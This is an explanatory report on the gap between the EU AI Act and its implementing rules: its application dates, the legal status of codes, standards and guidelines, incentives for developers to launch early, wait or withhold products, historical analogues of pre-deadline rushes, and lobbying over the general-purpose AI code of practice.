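# How AI developers behave between a framework law and its implementing rules

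## The gap between law and rules, and the EU AI Act's timetable

A framework law is a statute that sets general duties and leaves their detail to implementing rules, which can be regulations, codes of practice, technical standards, templates or guidelines. The gap is the period when the framework law exists but its implementing rules, or the power to enforce them, do not. It can last months or years. During the gap, a company may know that a duty is coming but not exactly what it will have to do, or it may know what to do before any authority can penalise it for not doing it.

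The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent framework law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the last of its main duties will apply four years later. It regulates AI systems according to their use. It also regulates what it calls general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into many products. The Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. US financial reform after the 2008 crisis and data protection law in Europe and California left similar gaps between law and rules, and researchers have had longer to measure what companies did during them. AI laws in the United States and South Korea have created newer gaps.

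### Why legislatures leave the detail for later

The EU has used the "New Approach" to product legislation since 1985. As the European Ombudsman explains, lawmakers limit a statute to essential requirements, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. Much of the AI Act follows this approach. Lawmakers had three further reasons to leave the detail on general-purpose models for later.

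One reason was speed. A parliament can agree that AI companies must manage serious risks long before anyone has agreed on how to measure them, and a general duty goes out of date more slowly than a detailed one. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Lawmakers introduced separate rules for general-purpose models only later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Lawmakers also wanted those rules to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, which was too soon for the usual standards procedure.

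Expertise was also missing. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, then-fellow Laura Caroli contrasted AI with aviation and energy, where engineers know what level of risk is intolerable and can measure it. The safety of advanced AI was a young field in which few companies had the necessary knowledge and risk management was not yet common practice. Only a handful of models reached the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing power used to train a model. Lawmakers could therefore require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but they had no settled practice to copy into the statute.

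The third reason was political. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding requirements for these models, because they considered such requirements untested, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The European Parliament wanted concrete duties in the statute. The final Act contains binding duties and a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Both sides could accept duties whose practical content was not yet settled. Such a compromise postpones the argument, because those unhappy with the statute can try again when the rules are written.

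Lawmakers sometimes keep a duty general on purpose, so that companies can choose their own methods and authorities can respond to new risks. When a company complains of legal uncertainty, the detail it wants may be late or may never have been planned.

### Three dates and the gaps between them

A company's position in the gap depends on three dates, which need not coincide: when the duty applies, when the rules specifying it exist, and when an authority can enforce it.

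If a duty applies before the detailed rules are ready, the company has to interpret the statute itself and bears the risk of guessing wrong. Providers of chatbots and image generators faced a mild version of this on 2 August 2026, when the Act's transparency duties began to apply. A voluntary code on marking AI-generated content was ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. But the Commission's guidelines on the same duties were still a draft, according to its press release of 30 July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

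Detailed requirements can also exist without enforcement. A company then knows what the authorities expect and already has a legal duty to do it, but faces no fine if it does not. Providers of general-purpose models were in this position for exactly a year from 2 August 2025. Their behaviour that year is a fairly direct test of how much companies comply when they know what is expected but cannot be fined.

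The legislature may instead postpone the duty if it sees that the detailed rules will not be ready. The EU did this for high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements because of how they are used. Postponement removes the risk that companies will guess wrong about what the rules require. It also means that a company that spent money to meet the old date has no legal advantage over one that waited.

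A date in the statute does not guarantee that an authority will be working by then, either. National bodies enforce the AI Act alongside the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. When enforcement began, the Commission noted that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

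### The AI Act's structure and dates

The Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters, and its substantive rules fall into four groups. Chapter II bans certain practices, such as social scoring. Chapter III covers high-risk systems. Chapter IV imposes transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. Chapter V sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

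Article 113 of the EU AI Act sets the date on which each part applies. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the current version, and *Article 113* on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website gives the dates as they stood in 2024.

| Date | What begins | Implementing rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | None yet | None |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions | Commission guidelines | The Commission counts from 2 August 2026 |
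| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Code, guidelines and template, all from July 2025 | Not until 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties; transparency duties | Code on marking content; guidelines on transparency still in draft days before | Same day |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material; marking duty for older generative systems | Code on marking content | Same day |
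| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Same as for new models | Same day |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | One standard by October 2026, the rest in development | Same day |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Same as for listed uses | Same day |

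Article 113 created the year without enforcement for general-purpose models. The chapters on these models and on penalties both applied from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

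The Act's prohibitions applied from February 2025, and the general provisions on penalties followed that August. Most of the chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities their means of investigation, began to apply only in August 2026, and the Commission treats that date as the start of enforcement. The Act's most serious breaches were therefore unlawful for eighteen months before authorities had all the means to pursue them.

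The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk dates because standards and national authorities were late. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Until that month, a provider of software for screening job applicants, for example, had a statutory deadline in August and only a pending amendment that might postpone it.

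Several legacy clauses complicate the timetable by exempting products already on the market or giving them more time to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* collects those in Article 111. Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months to start marking their output in machine-readable form. General-purpose models from before 2 August 2025 have two years to comply. A high-risk system can stay outside the new duties indefinitely if it reaches the market before its rules apply and its design does not change significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

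The high-risk clause also covers copies a company has not yet sold. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation, a company that has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the deadline may keep selling units of the same design without new certification. By postponing the deadline, the Omnibus also gave companies more time to qualify for this exemption.

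Lawmakers wanted providers to start complying before these dates but did not require it. A recital of the original Act encouraged providers of high-risk systems to begin early and voluntarily, and the Commission set up the AI Pact, which the European Commission's *AI Act* describes as an invitation to companies to meet the Act's key obligations ahead of time.

Measured from August 2024, the gap for new general-purpose models lasted two years. It will last at least three years and four months for high-risk systems in the listed uses and at least four years for those in regulated products, and could last longer if the standards are late again.

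### What legal force the implementing rules have

Implementing rules under the AI Act range from binding law to official opinion, and how much freedom a company has while it waits for a rule depends on which kind of rule it is.

Delegated and implementing acts are binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers the statute gives it. A delegated act can supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting within three months. For example, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where existing product laws protect people well enough that some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements need not apply. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law, such as how member states should run "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under supervision.

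Harmonised standards are voluntary, but anyone who follows one can gain a presumption of conformity, which in the words of the European Ombudsman means that manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this presumption one of the most widely misunderstood concepts in EU product law. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. It then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A finished standard brings no presumption until the Commission has cited it. A provider may instead rely on its own reading of the statute or on a lawyer's opinion, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out that it then has no presumption of conformity.

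The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows a standard on quality management still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and that its training data are suitable. CEN and CENELEC published a standard on quality management in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. By then the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models.

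If standards do not arrive, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and these also carry a presumption of conformity under Article 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act as first adopted. The Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards" when comparing standards with codes of practice, but that phrase is slightly too strong for the Act as a whole. The difference has been small in practice so far. In July 2026, lawmakers named common specifications among the instruments whose delay had made the postponement necessary.

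The Code of practice for general-purpose models, of 10 July 2025, is weaker. Independent experts drafted it after long consultation with companies and others, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company that formally agrees to follow one or more of them is a signatory. Article 55 lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code until a harmonised standard is published, and Article 53 does the same for the duties of all providers. A company that does not sign still has the statutory duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

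The Code does not grant a presumption of conformity, although many summaries say it does. The European Union confirmed this in recital 41 of the Omnibus, writing that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". The mistake is understandable. Caroli, writing about the first draft in 2024, expected the Code to have effects similar to a presumption, but added that the law did not allow anyone to call it one because only harmonised standards could provide it. Shorter accounts tend to omit that qualification. Following the Code is good evidence in a signatory's favour, and the AI Office may well accept it without argument, but the signatory cannot treat its compliance as settled in the way that a manufacturer following a cited standard can.

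The Omnibus also removed a power that might have strengthened the Code. The 2024 text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Under the amended Article 56, the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya prints alongside the article, the Commission may still impose common rules by implementing act if no code is finished in time or if the code proves inadequate. Companies that took part in the drafting knew of this alternative.

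The Commission's templates differ in legal status. The template for summarising training content, published on 24 July 2025, is mandatory for every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the code of practice. The Commission was also due to set a binding template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

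Guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission. They state how it interprets the Act, and the Commission says that its interpretation for general-purpose models "will guide enforcement". A company can dispute the guidelines in court, but it would be arguing against its own supervisor. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's alert, dates the guidelines on these models to 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code and six days before the template. Before their duties applied, providers had 23 days with the Code, 15 with the guidelines, and 9 with the template, the only one of the three documents they were obliged to use.

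### What a developer can do in the meantime

Between a framework law and its implementing rules, a company can release a product early, before a duty applies or in time to benefit from a legacy clause. It can delay a launch or an investment until the rules are clear. It can lobby over the undecided details or for a later start date. It can make voluntary promises, which are called pre-emptive self-regulation when they are meant to forestall or soften binding rules. It can change its conduct to fit a rule that is not yet final or enforceable, which is called anticipatory compliance. Or it can withhold a product from the market the law covers and sell it elsewhere. A large developer may do several of these at once, for different products or even for different chapters of the same code, so a single act seldom reveals its whole strategy.

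## Releasing early, waiting or holding back a product

A deadline in a framework law can bring a product launch forward or push it back. Legacy clauses favour an early launch because they spare products already on the market some or all of the cost of complying. Uncertainty about the detailed rules can favour waiting, since a company that launches before they are settled may have to change its product later. Some companies have kept products out of the EU, though they often blame laws other than the AI Act.

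### What an early launch saves

Suppose that complying with a duty costs an amount C and that the company discounts future costs at a yearly rate r. If it launches after the duty has begun to apply, it pays C at once. If it launches just before, and a legacy clause gives it T more years, it pays the same amount later, which in today's money is only C(1+r)^−T. Launching early therefore saves

C[1 − (1+r)^−T].

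A clause that exempts the product permanently saves all of C.

In a hypothetical example, compliance costs €5 million, the discount rate is 10% and the legacy clause defers the cost by two years. Paying two years later costs about €4.13 million in today's money, so the clause saves about €0.87 million. The formula also works for costs that recur every year indefinitely, as long as C is the present value of all of them.

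This saving would matter little to a large developer. A model that brings in €1.2 billion a year, another invented figure, earns €100 million a month, so it takes in the €0.87 million saving about every six hours. Its developer already has a strong reason to launch as soon as the model is ready, and the legacy clause adds almost nothing to that incentive. For a product that earns €10 million a year, however, the saving equals about a month's revenue, which might tempt a company to cut a few weeks of testing.

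The saving may be larger than the formula suggests, because developers replace their models quickly. A provider that withdraws an old model before the deferred duty begins may never bear the cost of complying for that model, which would make the deferral worth as much as a permanent exemption. But many compliance costs are shared across models. A provider that plans to release another model after the deadline will need a copyright policy and a way of documenting its training data anyway, so launching early saves only the work specific to the older model.

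Published estimates of the Act's costs are lower than €5 million. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems and models into compliance, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. The Act gives older general-purpose models a deferral and older high-risk systems a permanent exemption. If compliance costs €400,000, a two-year deferral saves about €69,000 at a 10% annual discount rate, while an exemption saves the full amount. For each euro of compliance cost, the incentive to launch early is therefore nearly six times as strong for high-risk systems as for general-purpose models.

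### What waiting saves

Now suppose nobody knows the final rule. A company can launch today or wait k months until the authorities publish it. If it launches today, the rule will force it to redesign the product with probability p, and the redesign will cost R more than making the same design choice before launch. Waiting saves pR on average but loses k months of profit at m a month, so waiting is more profitable only if pR is greater than km.

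If the chance of a redesign is 50% and the extra cost is €20 million, waiting saves an expected €10 million. A four-month wait is then worthwhile only for a product that would earn less than €2.5 million a month. The most profitable products are therefore the least likely to be held back, even if their developers complain most about uncertainty.

R is only the extra cost of making a change after launch. A provider can often rewrite a chatbot's user notices as cheaply after launch as before, so it gains nothing by waiting for the rule on notices. But a medical device manufacturer may have to repeat clinical tests after a change, and a developer cannot easily remove data from a model it has already trained. Uncertainty therefore delays investments that are hard to reverse more than it delays ordinary software. Economists have also looked for this pattern in US bank lending from the period when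 regulators were writing the rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law.

If systems launched before the deadline are permanently exempt, uncertainty about an unfinished rule can give providers of high-risk systems a reason to launch early instead of waiting. Suppose compliance will cost either €1 million or €9 million, with equal probability. A company that waits for the final rule may have to pay €9 million, while a company that launches before the deadline avoids either cost and saves €5 million on average. To keep the exemption, providers must forgo significant changes to the design.

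### Which products count as already on the market

The EU AI Act's *Article 111* contains the clauses for both kinds of product. Its cut-off dates after the Digital Omnibus are as follows.

| Product | On the EU market before | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Duties begin on 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system in a listed use | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | No high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly |
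| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2026) | No high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly |

The European Union delayed the duties for high-risk systems in regulated products by one year but gave their providers two more years to qualify for the exemption. The 2024 text had set 2 August 2026 as the exemption cut-off for all high-risk systems, although the duties for those in regulated products would begin only a year later. The manufacturer of a medical device launched in early 2027 would therefore have had to comply from August 2027. Lawmakers later tied the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules.

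The high-risk clause protects "operators", which include the employer or bank using a system as well as the company selling it. Customers may also prefer an exempt system because it spares them duties of their own. The clause does not protect anyone against the Act's prohibitions.

Providers of older general-purpose models have easier duties and more time to meet them. The European Commission expects them to publish a summary of training content by 2 August 2027, but accepts gaps if the information is unavailable or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must state and justify each gap. This allowance makes sense for a company that did not keep the necessary records in 2022, but it also means that launching early can reduce C as well as postpone it.

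The law firm Steptoe reads the Commission's guidelines to mean that a model reaches the market when its provider first makes it available in the EU, for example through a software library, a download or an API, which lets other companies' programs use the model. A provider can therefore meet the cut-off without a full consumer launch.

Whether a later version counts as a new model matters even more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow a model through its "lifecycle", which begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that this is the main training run on a large amount of data, which gives the model its general abilities. Smaller experiments may come before it, and developers may refine the model afterwards.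 According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider later does to the model is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model.

On that reading, a provider could keep releasing improved versions of a model from before August 2025 without losing the deferral, as long as they all came from the same pre-training run. Much of a model's improvement now comes from training after that run, so the older model could become considerably more capable while its legal status stayed the same. A court might disagree if a provider based years of new products on one old run.

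A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, though its duties cover only the modification. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that companies may choose how they estimate training compute if the result is accurate to within 30%. A company close to the one-third threshold therefore has some room to argue that it is above or below it.

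High-risk systems have no such numerical threshold. The Omnibus recitals allow further sales while the design "remains unchanged" but require full compliance only after a "significant change", which leaves the status of minor changes unclear. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. An exempt system may never have had this assessment. Providers that retrain a hiring tool every month on new data therefore cannot easily tell when their exemption ends.

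### Warnings of a rush to market

Critics saw the incentive while the Omnibus was still being negotiated. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported warnings from Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. Lagodinsky called the legacy clause "a loophole" and expected companies to rush out riskier systems especially, because those carry the most duties. Vranken predicted that some companies would "abuse this timeline" to save compliance costs. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, gave hiring software as an example of a system that could permanently escape oversight.

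The EDPB, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, asked lawmakers in January to consider keeping the original dates for high-risk systems (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, they had already objected in 2021 to exempting systems on the market. The postponement later made that exemption more generous.

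The critics described an incentive but, in Soares's report, named no company that had acted on it. The calculation above supports them on the direction of the incentive, since a permanent exemption saves the whole cost. But a provider may not want a product that it cannot significantly redesign, especially if competitors update theirs several times a year. The exemption is worth most for software that a provider can sell for a long time with few changes, such as a simple credit-scoring model, and worth little for products built on rapidly changing language models.

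### Measured rushes before other rules

Economists have measured rushes of this kind in fishing and forestry. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) studied the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California that belongs to Kiribati. Kiribati closed it to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015, but around 1 September 2013 people had already begun searching online for news of a full closure, so fishing crews had sixteen months to respond.

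The researchers used satellite data on vessel movements to estimate daily hours of fishing. They compared the future reserve with the waters around two other island groups in Kiribati, 500 to 1,000 km away, where boats caught mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar national rules. From January 2012 to August 2013, fishing followed almost the same trend in both areas. It then rose in the future reserve but not in the comparison waters. The researchers attributed a 130% increase in fishing effort to the expected closure. They found that this extra fishing was equivalent to a year and a half of the fishing that the ban would later prevent.

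This evidence is convincing because a general rise in tuna prices or a change in national policy would probably have affected the comparison waters as well as the reserve. The researchers could not observe what the captains expected, so they inferred the motive from the timing. But the difference between the two areas lasted until the closure, after which fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero.

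Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land. The restriction does not apply to land that could attract the species but does not yet contain it, so it might never affect a particular landowner. Owners of pine forest in North Carolina could therefore avoid it by cutting their trees before the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines, moved in. Protecting enough forest for a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

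In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) followed 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. They measured the risk of regulation by the number of nearby woodpecker colonies and controlled for the age, species and value of the trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated probability of harvest was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with many. Owners in high-risk areas cut trees 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier on average than those in low-risk areas. The researchers thought a few owners had probably cut much earlier, rather than all owners slightly earlier. The effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles, perhaps because some of those plots were already restricted.

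They roughly estimated that the early cutting removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies, depending on the distance used. A later study by Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. The government had meanwhile drafted lower habitat requirements and, in 1995, begun a programme that promised participating landowners no further restrictions if they protected a base population. The decline in early cutting is consistent with owners responding to expected cost, but the timing alone does not prove it.

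Researchers can also mistake a general increase in activity for a rush to beat a rule unless they compare it with activity the rule doesn't cover. The US government announced a marine reserve off New England on 15 September 2016 and closed it to most commercial fishing two months later. Tuna boats appeared inside the area during those months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found a similar increase just outside the boundary. Fishing conditions were good across the region that autumn. Boats in the affected fisheries had also done less than 1% of their fishing in the reserve, so they had little to gain from rushing to fish there before it closed.

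These cases suggest that people rush to act before a deadline only when they have enough notice and something valuable to secure. Providers of high-risk systems in listed uses have enough notice, since the Omnibus entered into force sixteen months before their new deadline, the same interval as in the Phoenix Islands. But they have less at stake than a fishing fleet. A captain loses the whole catch from a closed area, whereas an AI provider can keep selling after the deadline if it pays to comply. A captain can also redirect a boat within days, while a developer may need months to train and test a model. The landowners in the woodpecker study are a closer comparison, because they were avoiding a limited and uncertain cost. Most of them did not change their plans.

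### Launch dates around 2 August 2025

General-purpose models provide an early test of whether providers rush releases to gain more time to comply. Providers' duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, with a two-year deferral for models released before that date. If many providers had rushed, releases would have clustered just before the date and become less frequent afterwards.

OpenAI released GPT-5, the best-known launch of that summer, on 7 August, five days after the duties began and too late to qualify for the deferral. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European digital policy group, lists it with Google's Gemini 3, released in November, and Mistral's 3-series models, released around the start of December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss models came out on 5 August. xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July,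 early enough to qualify, but the date alone does not show whether the deferral influenced the timing.

OpenAI could apparently have gained two more years to comply by launching GPT-5 a week earlier. It did not, which is evidence against a simple rush to release before the deadline, though the model may just not have been ready. OpenAI may also have had little reason to hurry, because the saving was trivial compared with the revenue from a flagship model.

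The delay in enforcement further reduced the incentive to release early. A provider that intended to comply only when the Commission could fine it would pay for compliance in August 2026 if it released its model after the cut-off, and in August 2027 if it released before. On the earlier assumptions, this lowers the saving from early release from €0.87 million to about €0.41 million. Open Future's complaint that OpenAI had published no adequate summary of GPT-5's training data is consistent with a provider waiting until it could be fined, but is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to do so.

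A launch date also does not prove that a model is legally new. Under the Commission's guidelines, a product with a new name would likely count as the same model as an older product if both are built on the same pre-training run. Open Future treated GPT-5 as subject to the new duties, but an outsider could not confirm this without knowing which run the model came from, and could not learn that from its name.

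A proper test would cover every general-purpose model released in the EU over several years, including minor ones, and record when each became available through any channel. Researchers could then see whether July 2025 had more launches than competition and the normal release cycle would predict. They would also need a comparison, such as models just below the Act's thresholds or changes in the interval between a company's US and EU launches. US launch dates are a poor comparison because developers often release a model everywhere on the same day, so a European deadline could bring forward the American launch too.

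Knowing when each model was ready would help even more. If developers consistently shortened the time between the end of training and release for models due near the deadline, that would be stronger evidence of a rush than the launch dates. Knowing this would also show whether they had cut safety testing to release sooner, which would be the most worrying kind of rush.

Early release will be harder to detect among high-risk systems. Researchers could compare launches of hiring software with those of similar office software before December 2027, then look for a drop afterwards. But providers exempt under the clause also do not have to enter their systems in the EU database of high-risk systems, so researchers will have to find these products through sales material, public contracts or surveys of employers.

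### Products withheld from the EU

A company can also respond to uncertain rules by launching in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all. In July 2024 Meta said that it would release a multimodal version of its Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but would not offer it in the EU. It cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it released Llama 3.2 that September, its terms withheld the rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. The terms still allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built with these models.

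Data protection law seems to explain Meta's decision better than the AI Act does. A month before its July statement, Meta had paused plans to train its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, as the Irish data protection authority had requested. Also in July, it released Llama 3.1, a text model, in the EU. The largest version exceeded the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk and so would face the Act's strictest duties. Fear of the Act alone therefore does not explain why Meta withheld smaller models that could process images.

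In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and two functions for sharing and mirroring screens in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The law requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own, which Apple argued could endanger users' privacy and security. Apple released Apple Intelligence on European iPhones in the spring of 2025, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

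Late European launches also predate the AI Act. Google opened its chatbot Bard to EU users in July 2023, four months after its first release in the United States and Britain. It had postponed the launch when the Irish authority asked for more information on data protection. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU at the end of February 2025, more than two months after its US launch. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether such a delay reflects legal checks, limited computing capacity or the ordinary practice of starting in the home market.

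Companies also have an incentive to blame regulation, because saying that it has deprived Europeans of a product puts pressure on lawmakers, particularly while they are still writing the detailed rules. The explanation may still be true, but a company's conduct is better evidence of its reasons than its press statement. Meta's choice of which models to withhold, for example, was more informative than its general complaint about regulation.

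The AI Act could still make it worthwhile for some providers to withhold a product from the EU, because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. For a large company that earns 20% of its turnover in the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals 15% of its annual EU turnover. If it earns only 5% there, the same fine equals 60%. A company that makes a small share of its sales in the EU therefore risks much more relative to those sales, though it will rarely face the maximum fine.

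A licence that excludes Europe may not keep a model outside the Act's scope. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company counts as the model's provider. The licence can protect the original developer, but a European start-up that uses the model may take on duties it lacks the documents and expertise to fulfil.

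### Following the wording and defeating the purpose

Besides leaving the EU or beating a deadline, companies can reduce their obligations by arranging a product or a business so that a rule appears not to apply. Legal scholars use "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues apply the word to conduct that satisfies the AI Act's wording but runs against its purpose and saves the company money.

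Their taxonomy has three tiers. A company may try to put its product outside the Act altogether, fit it into an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or move it into a category with lighter duties. Facebook did something comparable when it moved non-European users from its Irish company to its American one before the EU's new data protection rules took effect in 2018.

One of their examples of leaving the Act's scope is a "human veneer". The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate with some autonomy. A provider might therefore present its software's output as mere advice, have a person approve every result, and argue that the combined process is not an AI system. People often rely too heavily on such advice, so the veneer could leave the risk almost unchanged. The legal argument looks weak because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that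 produce recommendations. Software that ranks job applicants still produces a recommendation if a recruiter makes the final choice.

A more plausible example concerns education, one of the Act's high-risk fields. A company could develop a tool suited to assessing students but market it as a general-purpose model, with education as only one of its uses. It would then face the duties for general-purpose models, which Yew and colleagues consider lighter than those for high-risk systems even when the model poses systemic risk. Schools could still use it much as they would a dedicated assessment tool. The strategy has limits because the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material. A company that advertises its product to schools for grading exams would struggle to deny that purpose later.

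Yew and colleagues hypothesised these strategies from the wording of the AI Act and from companies' responses to other laws. They acknowledge that there was little evidence of actual avoision under the Act when they wrote in 2025. Investigators can use the taxonomy to decide where to look, but not to estimate how common avoision is.

The gap makes such strategies easier to try. Until authorities publish their interpretation or decide a case, a company can defend a convenient reading of a vague term and change its position later if the authorities disagree. Early launches raise a similar difficulty. Lawmakers wrote the legacy clause deliberately, so a company that finishes a hiring tool in 2027 and sells it before December is using the law as they intended. A company that sells one unfinished copy to a friendly customer, only to exempt the thousands that follow, complies with much the same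 wording but comes far closer to avoision.

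## Lobbying over the EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies can also try to change a rule while it is still being drafted. Providers of general-purpose models had a little over nine months to influence the Code of practice, from the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 to the final text on 10 July 2025. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act had already set their duties, so the argument was about how much they would have to do to show compliance.

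### How the experts drafted the Code

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The AI Office organised the work, but thirteen outside experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four groups. The Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it.

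The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, some of which presumably sent several people.

Before drafting, the chairs had the results of a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. They also had the results of a workshop for model providers, according to a Commission notice reproduced in The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. They then published three drafts, and after each one participants could send written comments and discuss the text in the working groups.

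| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The first draft drew 354 responses, and the chairs had three weeks to read them and publish a new version. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) warned participants not to read much into unchanged text, because the chairs might not have reached it yet. A company that did not get the changes it wanted in the December draft therefore had good reason to ask again.

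The third draft arrived nearly a month late, and the final text missed the legal deadline by almost ten weeks.

### Who could meet the chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation on 30 April 2025 with LobbyControl, a German group that also monitors lobbying. The researchers interviewed participants, several anonymously, and read lobby papers. They found that the chairs held workshops only for model providers. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half the total, were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Mistral and other European developers also took part. The remaining 350 or so organisations could not attend, and participants said the AI Office never sent them the minutes it had promised.

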